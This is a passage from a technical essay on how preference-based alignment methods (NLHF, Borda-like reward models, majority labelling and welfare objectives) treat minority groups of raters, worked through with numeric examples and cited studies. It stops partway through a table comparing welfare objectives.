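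The smallest group does better than the middle group, which has 35 percent of raters. The smallest group is more likely to get its first choice, and it gets its last choice 20 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the middle group. Because it has the advantage on both counts, it does better however strongly raters feel about their choices.

This happens because each response's probability equals the margin in the vote between the other two. A gets 0.5 because B beats C by 0.5. Only the group that ranks C first prefers C to B, and that group ranks A second, so A's probability is 1 minus twice that group's share. Whenever three groups have these rankings and each is smaller than half, a response's probability is 1 minus twice the share of raters who rank it second.

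A group can therefore grow without making its favourite response more likely. If the B supporters rise from 35 to 40 percent and the C supporters fall from 25 to 20 percent, B's probability stays at 0.2, while A's rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

Mixing does not remove the sudden jump at 50 percent either. With 49 percent of raters in the A group, 30 percent in the B group and 21 percent in the C group, the lottery chooses A with probability 0.58, B with 0.02 and C with 0.40. If the A group gains two percentage points, it becomes a majority and the lottery always chooses A, so C's probability falls from 0.40 to zero.

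Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a lottery allows for nuance by capturing a lack of agreement among individuals. It does so only when majority preferences form a cycle among the top responses. If a population splits 51 to 49 between two responses, the lottery always picks the majority's response, even though the population is about as divided as it could be.

### How often cycles appear in real data

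To tell whether a prompt has a Condorcet winner, researchers need many people to compare the same responses. Public datasets rarely include such comparisons, so the evidence is mostly about comparisons of whole models or other kinds of choice.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looked for cyclic patterns in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. After removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, the study had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. It measured the cyclic share, which is the share of variation in the log-odds of winning that no set of scores could reproduce. This share was 4.2 percent, compared with an average of 2.5 percent in simulations where scores explained everything except sampling noise. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

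The effect is therefore detectable but small. It also doesn't establish that any majorities form a cycle. If A beats B narrowly, B beats C easily and A beats C only narrowly, no scores fit the votes exactly, but A still beats everything. A maximal lottery for LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) puts all its weight on one model. The study also pools votes across prompts and people, which can create cyclic patterns, as its discussion notes. A tendency for one model to beat another is little evidence of whether one response to a particular question would beat all its rivals.

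Data from ordinary polls suggest that cycles are much rarer when there are more voters. *BallotRank* (2026) examined 22,309 polls from a free online voting service and found a Condorcet winner in 73.62 percent of them. Some of the rest may have had ties instead of cycles, since many online polls are small. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found cycles in 17 percent of nonpolitical polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1 percent of those with at least 100 and 1.2 percent of those with at least 300, as one would expect if small samples cause many of the cycles.

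Cycles are easy to find when there are very few voters and many options. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated performance measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters in a contest between language models. It found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. The figure is high partly because the study tried every combination of three measures from a list of six and counted a subject if any combination produced a cycle. Speed and accuracy measures also have less in common than most pairs of human raters.

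Papers on training methods often assume that cyclic preferences are common. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that human preferences often show cyclic patterns, and they propose a preference model with separate parts for scores and cycles. The model improves accuracy on a standard benchmark for reward models. But the experiments that test cycles directly use synthetic data, so they show that the model can learn a cycle but don't establish that raters often produce one.

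The closest evidence about individual outputs comes from graphic design. *TASTE* (2026) collected designers' rankings of AI-generated graphics on nine criteria, such as typography and visual hierarchy. Random rankings would have produced cycles 21.1 percent of the time. The observed rate was no higher than that for any criterion, and it was significantly lower for four.

*TASTE* concludes that the designers had a weak shared order of preference and were not divided into factions, because factions would have pushed the cycle rate above the random level. That reasoning works for factions like Ana, Bob and Carla, whose rankings form a circle, but not for two opposed camps. If 60 percent of raters have one ranking and 40 percent have its exact reverse, the majority's ranking decides every vote and no cycle can occur. A stable minority that loses every vote would therefore produce a low cycle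 rate.

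## How much of the effect survives in a trained model

The all-or-nothing result assumes a game with no KL penalty. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* states its results on collapse and mixing in the limit where the penalty's weight goes to zero. In practice developers keep some penalty, so a response that loses the vote still has some probability. That probability depends on the penalty, the size of the majority and the reference policy from which training starts.

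### The equilibrium with a penalty

Munos and colleagues charge each player for moving away from the reference policy, so the first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, π_ref) + τ KL(π′, π_ref)

where τ is the weight of the penalty. They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy π. At that point neither player can gain by moving a little probability from one response to another, so the quantity

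P(y ≻ π) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

must be the same for every response y. Here P(y ≻ π) is the chance that a rater prefers y to a response drawn from π. Rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which better options get more probability but worse ones still get some.

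The policy appears on both sides of the formula, so in general a computer has to search for it. With two responses the circularity disappears. Suppose π produces a with probability p, and write P for P(a ≻ b). Against a response drawn from π, a wins with probability p/2 + (1 − p)P, and b wins with probability p(1 − P) + (1 − p)/2. The difference is P − ½ whatever p is, so

logit π(a) = logit π_ref(a) + (P(a ≻ b) − ½)/τ

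where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, a ends up with these probabilities:

| Share of raters who prefer a | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.510 | 0.525 | 0.731 | over 0.999 |
| 60% | 0.599 | 0.731 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 70% | 0.690 | 0.881 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
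| 90% | 0.832 | 0.982 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 100% | 0.881 | 0.993 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

The penalty turns the step at 50 percent into a smooth curve. At τ = 0.25 the curve is close to proportional for narrow majorities, but a response that every rater rejects still appears 12 percent of the time (last row), because the penalty raises the probability of bad answers as well as minority favourites.

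Munos and colleagues used a much weaker penalty in their text summarization experiments, choosing τ = 0.008 after trying values between 0.005 and 0.02. With that penalty and an even reference policy, a 51 percent majority gets its response 78 percent of the time, leaving 22 percent for the minority's response. Against a 60 percent majority, the minority's response would appear about four times in a million. So a penalty of this size helps a minority only when the vote is nearly tied, and in that case the policy is still sensitive to sampling error.

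The penalty also changes the result when no response beats all others. In the earlier example with groups of 40, 35 and 25 percent, the maximal lottery gave their favourites probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. With an even reference policy and τ = 0.1, the probabilities become about 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24. The 35 percent group's favourite is now more likely than the 25 percent group's, and the probabilities happen to be close to the group sizes.

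### Comparing the penalty with RLHF's

RLHF with a KL penalty has a similar solution, with the reward r(y) in place of P(y ≻ π). If the Bradley–Terry model fits, the difference in reward between two responses equals logit P(a ≻ b), so

logit π(a) = logit π_ref(a) + logit P(a ≻ b)/τ

Halpern and colleagues warn that when the penalty is weak, even a small reward gap can move a lot of probability. A 51 percent majority produces a gap of only 0.04, but at τ = 0.01 that is enough to bring the probability of *a* to 0.98, compared with 0.73 under NLHF.

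Near an even split, logit P is about four times as large as P − ½, so the same τ restrains RLHF less than NLHF. But developers choose τ separately for each method, and Munos and colleagues settled on 0.05 for their RLHF baseline and 0.008 for NLHF. With those values, the two formulas give a 51 percent majority its response 69 percent of the time under RLHF and 78 percent under NLHF, so NLHF favors the majority more.

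The formulas differ more for large majorities. As a vote approaches unanimity, the Bradley–Terry reward gap grows without limit, while P − ½ never exceeds ½. In a two-way choice, NLHF can therefore multiply the odds of a response by at most e^(1/(2τ)).

### How the reference policy affects a minority

The first term in both formulas has nothing to do with the raters. Suppose 51 percent prefer a, and τ is 0.01 under NLHF. The minority's response b then gets the following probability:

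| Probability of b in the reference policy | Probability of b after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 90% | 77% |

The minority is the same size in every row, but its response does better when the reference policy already favoured it. If the reference policy never produces b, the trained policy never will. A minority whose views were common in the pretraining text therefore has an advantage over an equally large minority whose views were rare there.

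The vote can still outweigh this advantage. If support for b falls from 49 to 45 percent, the 77 percent in the last row drops to about 6 percent.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, measured how uneven reference policies are. For each prompt, they drew two responses from the model and divided the first response's probability by the sum of both. For both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the result was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences between the same responses were spread more evenly. They suggest that length may be one reason, since a language model multiplies together the probabilities of the words or word fragments in a response, which usually makes a longer response much less probable.

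This measurement probably overstates the problem for minority raters. It compares exact strings of text, but raters mostly care whether they get an answer they like, in any wording. Suppose every wording of answer A beats every wording of answer B by the same majority, and raters are evenly split between wordings of the same answer. The two-response formula then applies to the two answers, with each answer's reference probability summed over its wordings. A long answer may be common overall even if each of its many wordings is very improbable.

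### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for cases in which a policy virtually disregards minority preferences. If the penalty is too weak, the response preferred by even a small majority gets nearly all the probability. Collapse can also occur with a stronger penalty if the reference policy is very uneven, because the reference policy then determines the outcome and the votes hardly matter. This second kind can favour a minority if the reference policy already gave its preferred response a higher probability.

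Their alternative is preference matching, in which the policy reproduces the balance of opinion in the reward model:

π(y) = e^(r(y)) / Σ e^(r(y′)), summed over every response y′

With two responses, this policy turns a 51 to 49 split among raters into probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. With more than two, under the Luce model described earlier, it gives each response a probability equal to the chance that a rater ranks it first, as random dictatorship does.

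Preference matching and random dictatorship can differ when raters fall into groups with fixed rankings. In the earlier example, half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, so all three responses get the same score. Preference matching then gives B a probability of one third, while random dictatorship gives it a probability of zero.

To find a training objective that produces matching, Xiao and colleagues add an unknown function R(π(y)) to the reward and ask what R must be. At the optimum, the quantity

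r(y) + R(π(y)) + π(y)R′(π(y))

has to be the same for every response. In a matching policy, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this gives a differential equation whose solution is

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The two constants don't affect which policy is best, so only −log π matters. Its average is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. Matching therefore requires an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1. The usual KL penalty achieves matching only if τ is 1 and the reference policy gives every response the same probability, which no useful language model does.

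Applying the entropy bonus directly damaged the text. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity, which is lower when a model can predict text more easily, rose from about 7 under ordinary RLHF to 2,344 with the bonus. Nearly all possible strings are meaningless, so an objective that spreads probability over all strings produces a lot of meaningless text. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to responses that were reasonably likely under the reference policy, and kept a KL penalty for the rest.

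This version came closer to the reward model's preferences. The KL divergence between the two on pairs of responses, which would be zero for a perfect match, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

For Llama-2-7B, however, the model that matched better on pairs of responses had less varied output than ordinary RLHF, as measured by entropy (0.79 against 1.05), and its responses were more than twice as long on average. The experiment also used the reward model as the standard, so it provides no direct evidence about whether any group of raters got more of what it wanted.

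### Changing the payoff of the game

Changing the payoff to an increasing function Ψ of the preference probability does not stop a Condorcet winner from getting all the probability. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, by Zhekun Shi, Kaizhao Liu and colleagues, also examines what such a change can achieve when there is no winner, again without ties or a KL penalty. If Ψ is continuous, three properties require the following conditions, and the conditions are also sufficient:

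| Property | Condition for a majority share t above ½ |
|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner gets all the probability | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) > Ψ(1 − t) |
| Also, the policy mixes responses whenever there is no winner | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) > 2Ψ(1 − t) |
| Only responses in the Smith set get any probability | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) > 2Ψ(1 − t) |

The third condition requires one player's gain to equal the other's loss, with both measured from the payoff for an even split. The ordinary payoff Ψ(t) = t and the log-odds both meet this condition. Squaring the probability meets only the first two conditions, because a big win raises the payoff more than an equally big loss lowers it.

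For example, suppose 51 percent of raters prefer any of three versions of answer A to any of three versions of answer B, and the other 49 percent prefer the reverse. Within each answer, the three versions form a cycle in which each beats the next by two to one. Ordinary NLHF never produces B. With the squared payoff, the equilibrium gives B's versions a combined probability of about 23 percent, but this falls to zero at a 52 to 48 split. The squared payoff also doesn't help a minority whose preferred answer loses to a Condorcet winner.

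The conditions also apply to errors in a learned preference model, since these errors act like a change in the payoff. Shi and colleagues show that a Condorcet winner still gets all the probability if the model identifies every majority correctly, even if it misjudges the size of the majorities, and they present this as a sign of robustness. But for a group on one side of a 51 to 49 split, an error of two percentage points can determine whether its response gets all the probability or none. Shi and colleagues also note that several preference models in use do not guarantee that P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ a) add up to 1, so the trained policy may produce responses outside the Smith set.

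No choice of Ψ can guarantee preference matching. Payoffs that select Condorcet winners fail because they give the winner under Bradley–Terry preferences a probability of 1 instead of its matching share. Shi and colleagues prove that other smooth payoffs fail too.

Their theorem assumes that the payoff for playing response i against response j depends only on the ratio of their target probabilities, which is all that a Bradley–Terry comparison reveals. When both players choose the same response, the payoff is a constant C. If the target policy is to be the only equilibrium, it must leave the opponent indifferent among all responses. The payoff has to achieve this for every possible target, which restricts it to the form

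f(x) = A + B log x + D/x

where x is the ratio. The logarithm has to go, because it makes the opponent's result depend on how common the opponent's response is in the target. The term D/x can work only if C changes with the number of possible responses, and nobody knows that number for a language model. If both terms go, every match pays the same amount, so every policy is an equilibrium and the target is no longer unique.

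This impossibility applies to the game without a penalty or bonus. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds payoff is r(y) − r(y′), so the opponent's choice doesn't affect a player's best policy. Adding an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 then produces exact preference matching, and the game reduces to the method of Xiao and colleagues.

### What happens in training

The equilibrium formula assumes that the reference policy stays fixed, but some methods update it during training. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implemented the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, which trains in rounds and uses the latest policy as the reference for the next round. In the idealized version with two responses, each round adds (P − ½)/τ to the logit of a, so three rounds have the same effect as dividing τ by three. With an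 even starting policy, τ = 0.01 and a 51 percent majority, a reaches 73 percent after one round and 95 percent after three. With further rounds, the probability of b approaches zero.

The practical version departs further from the theory. A language model scores several responses against a rubric, and the method keeps only pairs with a large enough difference in score. It then treats the higher-scoring response in each pair as an almost certain winner. A pair on which people are closely divided may therefore be dropped or counted as nearly unanimous. Tsai and colleagues state that the practical version does not inherit the theoretical guarantees.

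Something similar can happen with human raters. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments reduce disagreement to a majority vote before training. If an NLHF preference model learned from such labels, a 51 percent majority would appear unanimous. At τ = 0.1, with an even reference policy, this would raise the probability of the majority's response from 0.525 to 0.993. A penalty that seems strong enough to protect a minority may therefore fail if developers prepare the data this way.

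Evaluations of these methods mostly report overall win rates. Tsai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for three rounds and raised its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7 to 45.3 percent. GPT-4o also judged the comparisons and had scored the training responses. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) compares several Nash methods, treating a single fine-tuned model's preferences as the ground truth. Such results measure how well the trained model matches the judge's preferences, but not how training affected people who disagree with the judge.

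*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the game to more than two players and reports better results with heterogeneous annotators. The additional players are other policies, such as earlier versions of the model. In the version with theoretical guarantees, all players have the same preference function, so adding players does not represent a minority rater group separately.

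Overall win rates also barely change when a minority loses its preferred response in a close vote. Suppose 51 percent of raters prefer a to b. A policy that always produces a would win 50.5 percent of comparisons against one that produces b 49 percent of the time and a otherwise. Munos and colleagues estimated each of their win rates from 2,000 comparisons, with a margin of error of up to 2.3 percentage points. A test of that size could not reliably distinguish the two policies, although one gives the minority its preferred response about half the time and the other never does.

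Group-level results for Nash-trained models are hard to find, as are measurements of how much their answers vary on questions that divide raters. The colour experiment on Gemma 2 measured output shares, but without a KL penalty. Measuring variety alone would not be enough, because a model can vary the majority's answer without ever producing the minority's. A direct test would use prompts where the split among raters is known, count how often the model gives each side's answer before and after training, and repeat this with KL penalties of different strengths. Until someone does this, estimates of how often a trained model still gives the minority's answer depend mainly on the formulas and their assumptions.

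## How Borda-style reward models treat the same minority

Reward models follow the Borda count, a different voting rule from NLHF's, which sometimes ranks a minority's favourite above a response that a majority prefers. How much a minority can rely on this depends on which responses developers happen to compare and how they prepare the labels.

### Why a fitted reward ranks responses by Borda score

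Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for RLHF with raters who disagree. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

The proof that Halpern and colleagues give is short. Suppose developers draw the two responses in each comparison independently from a distribution D. The Borda score of a response y is then

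Borda(y) = average of P(y ≻ z) over responses z drawn from D

where a response ties with itself. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model means choosing the scores r that minimize

L(r) = −average of P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over y and z drawn from D

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each score r(y) must be zero. That derivative is

D(y) · average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]

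and setting it to zero gives

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The model's predicted win rate for y equals y's actual win rate. The predicted win rate depends on y only through r(y) and rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues added a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a solution without changing the ranking. They also trained a model on artificial data in which a hidden variable affected people's choices, and the learned scores closely matched the Borda scores. With such a reward model and no KL penalty, RLHF gives all the probability to the response with the highest Borda score. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward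 model.

### Two responses, then three

When there are two responses, each one's Borda score depends only on the vote between them, so the majority's response scores higher. RLHF and NLHF both choose that response, and neither protects the minority.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college. NLHF would do the same, because the majority prefers the answer without the grant.

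With three responses, the methods can disagree, as they do in the five-person colour example. To calculate Borda totals, each person gives a colour one point for every colour they rank below it:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people: red, green, blue | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Three people: blue, red, green | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 2 |

Red wins, although three out of five people prefer blue to it. The maximal lottery always picks blue.

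Including green changes the result between red and blue, even though green comes last. The two red supporters rank green between red and blue, so each gives red a lead of two points over blue. The three blue supporters rank red directly below blue, so each gives blue a lead of only one. These leads total four points for red and three for blue, so red finishes one point ahead.

More generally, suppose a share s of raters ranks red first and blue last, with g other responses in between, and everyone else ranks blue first and red second. Red has the higher Borda score if s(g + 1) is greater than 1 − s, that is, if s is greater than 1/(g + 2). The minority therefore needs more than a third of the raters when there is one response in between, and more than a tenth when there are eight.

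Borda treats the number of responses a rater ranks between two others as if it measured how strongly the rater prefers one to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Borda score averages the percentile at which each rater ranks a response, regardless of how much the rater values it. The red supporters' rankings therefore count the same whether they care deeply about avoiding blue or barely distinguish the three colours.

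The best Bradley–Terry fit to this example also predicts that 58 percent of people prefer red to blue, when only 40 percent do. This happens because one set of scores has to account for all three votes, and red's unanimous win over green raises red's score.

The majority could make blue win by misreporting its preferences. If two of the three blue supporters claimed to prefer green to red, red's total would fall to 5 and blue would win with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters under RLHF may have an incentive to misreport in this way.

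### The Gemma experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested these predictions with Gemma 2. For each comparison, they drew two different colours and a person at random, and recorded which colour that person preferred. They trained one copy of the model as a reward model and used it to train a second copy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained a third copy with SPO, which compares the model's own answers with each other.

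| Population | Trained with PPO | Trained with SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue only, three of five people prefer blue | Blue | Blue |
| The same people, with green added | Red | Blue |
| Three-way cycle | Green | Each colour about a third of the time |

Where the table gives a single colour, the model named it with a probability close to 1. Adding green switched the PPO copy from blue to red, although nobody's preference between blue and red had changed.

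Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this switch a failure of RLHF because they think a model should follow the majority and ignore irrelevant alternatives. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also lists Borda's departures from majority rule among the known flaws that RLHF inherits. However, the two people who like red best are better off with the switch.

In the cycle, all three colours have the same Borda score, so small chance differences in training determine which one gets the highest reward. Maura-Rivero and colleagues call green's win arbitrary. One third of the population, determined by chance, therefore always gets its favourite colour, and the rest never do.

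The experiments isolate the effect of the voting rules, but under easy conditions. The SPO copy received the dataset's percentages directly, so it did not have to learn a preference model. The comparisons also covered the three colours equally, which developers cannot arrange for every possible answer to an open question.

### The result depends on which responses developers compare

The Borda score is an average over the responses that developers sample, so changing the sample can change the winner. Suppose developers draw green with probability g in the five-person example. Red's Borda score minus blue's is 0.5g − 0.1, regardless of how they split the remaining probability between red and blue. Red wins only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sample.

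The responses that raters compare usually come from a language model. The reward favours blue if that model rarely answers "green", and red if it often does. The outcome for the minority can therefore depend on how often the model gives each answer, even when the raters and their opinions stay the same.

Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Suppose the sample may also include a second shade of green or blue, which everyone ranks directly below the original shade:

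| Colours compared | Red's total | Blue's total | Highest Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue | 2 | 3 | Blue |
| Red, green, blue | 7 | 6 | Red |
| Red, blue, two greens | 12 | 9 | Red |
| Red, green, two blues | 9 | 11 | Blue |

Adding one shade of blue gives the majority its favourite again. Here the maximal lottery always picks blue, because three out of five people rank it first. If people could not tell the shades apart and chose between them at random, green would fall below a fifth of the sample only with at least four equally common blues.

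Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward fitting is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way. They also tested this sensitivity on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini. The same model played three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. When they trained a neural network on the original comparisons, descriptions that mentioned romance had the highest average reward. After they added near-duplicates, descriptions that mentioned art did.

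Their solution is to give less weight to responses that resemble others in the dataset. They represent each response as a point in space and set its weight to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. For example, three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the last one is added at (0.9, 1), the two copies have weights of about 0.40 and 0.03, and the other two weights fall slightly to 0.34 and 0.24. With these weights, the average rewards of the three Paris topics stayed roughly the same after the near-duplicates were added.

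The method still ranks responses by a Borda score, but it averages over the space of possible responses instead of over the sample. In the colour example, red would win if green's weight were above a fifth. The minority's result would then depend on how much of the space lies closest to green. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers have to decide which responses count as close, and that the guarantee holds only relative to that choice. Procaccia and colleagues add that their Paris test does not show how common the problem is in practice.

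Maximal lotteries have a weakness here too. Halpern and colleagues note that adding an exact copy of a response doesn't affect them, but adding a near-copy can change them sharply. If a slim majority prefers a reworded version of the winning response to the original, the new version can receive all the probability. This matters little to a minority that objects to the substance of the answer, which is the same in both versions.

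### Compromises and divisive responses

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as rewarding broad acceptability. A response that most people find fairly good can beat one that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. Critics complain that this favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

A minority can benefit from Borda scoring if a compromise is available. In the earlier example of political essays, 51 percent of raters rank the essays A, C, B and 49 percent rank them B, C, A, where C sets out both sides. The Borda scores against the other essays are 0.51 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.49 for B, so A wins narrowly, as it does under NLHF. If a weaker balanced essay is added, which both camps rank just below C, then C's score rises to 0.67, while A and B stay at 0.51 and 0.49. RLHF would then produce C, whereas NLHF would still produce A every time.

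The advantage grows with the number of responses. Suppose everyone ranks the same compromise second out of n responses, a majority agrees on a favourite, and the minority ranks that favourite last. The compromise has the higher Borda score if the minority's share is greater than 1/(n − 1), which is about 11 percent with ten responses. However, the minority has to rank every extra response between the compromise and the majority's favourite. Adding responses that everyone ranks below both would not help.

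Borda helps a minority get its favourite only if enough of the other raters find that response acceptable. If a share s of raters, below one half, ranks a response first and everyone else ranks it last, its Borda score against the other responses is s. Borda scores average one half, because every comparison has one winner and one loser, so some other response must score higher. NLHF also rules out the minority's favourite in this case, because it loses every pairwise vote.

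When majorities form a cycle, using Borda instead of the maximal lottery can help one minority and hurt another. In the earlier example with groups of 40, 35 and 25 percent, the maximal lottery chose B, the 35 percent group's favourite, only 20 percent of the time. B has the highest Borda score, so RLHF without a KL penalty would always produce it. The 25 percent group, which ranks B last, would then get it every time.

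Examples like these cannot show which rule is better for people overall, because votes don't record how much each result matters to them. Gölz and colleagues compare the rules' worst cases, measuring the average utility each rule achieves as a share of the best achievable average. When raters' choices closely follow their utilities, Borda guarantees at most about half the share that maximal lotteries guarantee.

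### Majority labels turn Borda into Copeland's rule

Many developers collect several opinions on each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that a reward fitted to such labels ranks responses by Copeland's rule, which counts how many pairwise majority votes each response wins, instead of producing the Borda ranking of the original opinions.

This follows from the Borda theorem. After the majority vote, every preference probability is 0 or 1, so a response's average win rate is the share of other responses it beats.

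In the five-person example, blue wins two votes, red wins one and green wins none, so the reward now favours blue. A response that beats all others, called a Condorcet winner, wins every vote and gets the highest score. Majority labelling therefore prevents Borda from choosing a minority's favourite over a Condorcet winner. This happens before training begins, and no one could tell from the final dataset alone that the minority had existed.

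*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Jiancong Xiao and others that RLHF follows pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. These labels are also 0 or 1, but they do not always match the majority of the population. If raters split 60 to 40 on a pair and a randomly chosen rater labels it, the label favours the minority 40 percent of the time.

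### Restricted reward models can reverse a unanimous preference

If every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response has a higher Borda score. A reward model that could score each response independently would therefore respect unanimous preferences. But real reward models calculate scores from shared parameters, so changing one response's score changes the scores of others.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study a simple case in which each response has a fixed list of numerical features and the reward is a weighted sum of them. They prove that fitting such a model can reverse a unanimous preference. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) found an incorrect value in the proof, but it is easy to correct and the result stands.

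The proof uses an example with two features and three responses: a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). Suppose two-thirds of raters value a response at the sum of its features, and the rest value it at the negative of its first feature.

- The larger group ranks the responses a, b, c, and the smaller group ranks them c, b, a.
- Because the two rankings are exact opposites, the best fit puts b's score halfway between the other two. A weighted sum can do this only by ignoring the second feature.
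- Now add a near-copy of each response, which barely changes the best fit. Put the copy of c at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups value this copy at 0.01 and c at 0, so every rater prefers the copy.
- The copy has a lower first feature than c, so the reward model gives it a lower score.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) give an intuitive explanation in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. When raters disagree, large score differences increase the loss because they make some raters' choices very improbable under the model. This limits the size of the weights. Within that limit, comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features have the most influence on the weights. A unanimous preference between two similar responses has little influence, so the fitted model may get it wrong.

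A more flexible model may not solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the reversal can still happen with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with small neural networks with one hidden layer and a limit on their parameters. They guarantee unanimity for weighted sums in an idealized setting, where the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the differences are equally large, but the reward can still contradict a majority there.

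They acknowledge that perfect agreement is unlikely in a large pool of raters, and consider the problem more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. The more important consequence for minority groups of people is that a reward model can depart from the Borda ranking in either direction, for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences.

Nasipuri and colleagues used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground, to measure how often such reversals occur. In each case, five people had ranked four statements. The researchers sampled 500 questions at a time, converted each statement into 768 features and used the Bradley–Terry method to fit a reward that was a weighted sum of those features. The reward reversed 2.24 percent of unanimous preferences and 22.71 percent of other majority preferences.

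In more than a fifth of the divided pairs, the reward favoured the statement that only one or two of the five people preferred. Some of these reversals may reflect Borda's ordinary departures from majority rule, and others the limits of a weighted sum. A different fitting method that directly penalizes reversed pairs avoided much of the error, reducing the two rates to 0.44 and 1.72 percent with the same features.

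Ge and colleagues prove that no rule limited to weighted sums can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the winner of each majority vote. They propose a rule, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, that fills the ranking from the top. At each position, the eligible responses are those that a weighted sum can place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and the rule picks the one with the most majority wins. This guarantees unanimity if a weighted sum can represent each rater's ranking. The rule also puts a response first if a majority ranks it first, so in the five-person example it would choose blue, and the minority would lose the advantage that Borda gave it.

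## How welfare objectives treat the same minority

Welfare objectives are meant to account for how strongly raters feel, which votes do not record. They are based on the assumption that each response has a utility for each rater, a number for how much that rater values it. The goal is to find the policy with the best overall utilities, and what counts as best depends on how the objective combines the utilities of raters who disagree.

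Suppose a slim majority has a weak preference for a, and everyone else has a strong preference for b:

| Share of raters | Utility of a | Utility of b |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 49% | 0 | 1 |

The average utility is 0.051 for a and 0.49 for b. If all raters vote for the response they prefer, a wins by 51 to 49 and NLHF always produces a, although b's average utility is almost ten times as high.

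### Three welfare functions

Utilitarian welfare is the average utility across raters. *The Sign Estimator* is one of several recent papers that treat it as the proper target for training, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends the choice by appeal to widely accepted axioms. Maximin welfare is the utility of the worst-off person or group. Nash welfare is the product of everyone's utilities, and maximizing it is the same as maximizing the average logarithm of utility. (It shares a name with NLHF but has nothing to do with Nash equilibria.)

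Halpern and colleagues illustrate the difference with a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 and another that gives half the raters 3 and the other half 1. Utilitarian welfare ranks them equally because their averages are the same. Maximin and Nash welfare both rank the first response higher. Maximin compares the lowest utilities, which are 2 and 1. Nash welfare multiplies utilities, and for one rater from each half the products are 4 and 3.

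In the example with a and b, let p be the probability that the policy produces a. The 51 percent then get an average utility of 0.1p, and the 49 percent get 1 − p. The objectives choose very different policies:

| Objective | Probability of a | Utility for the 51% | Utility for the 49% | Average utility |
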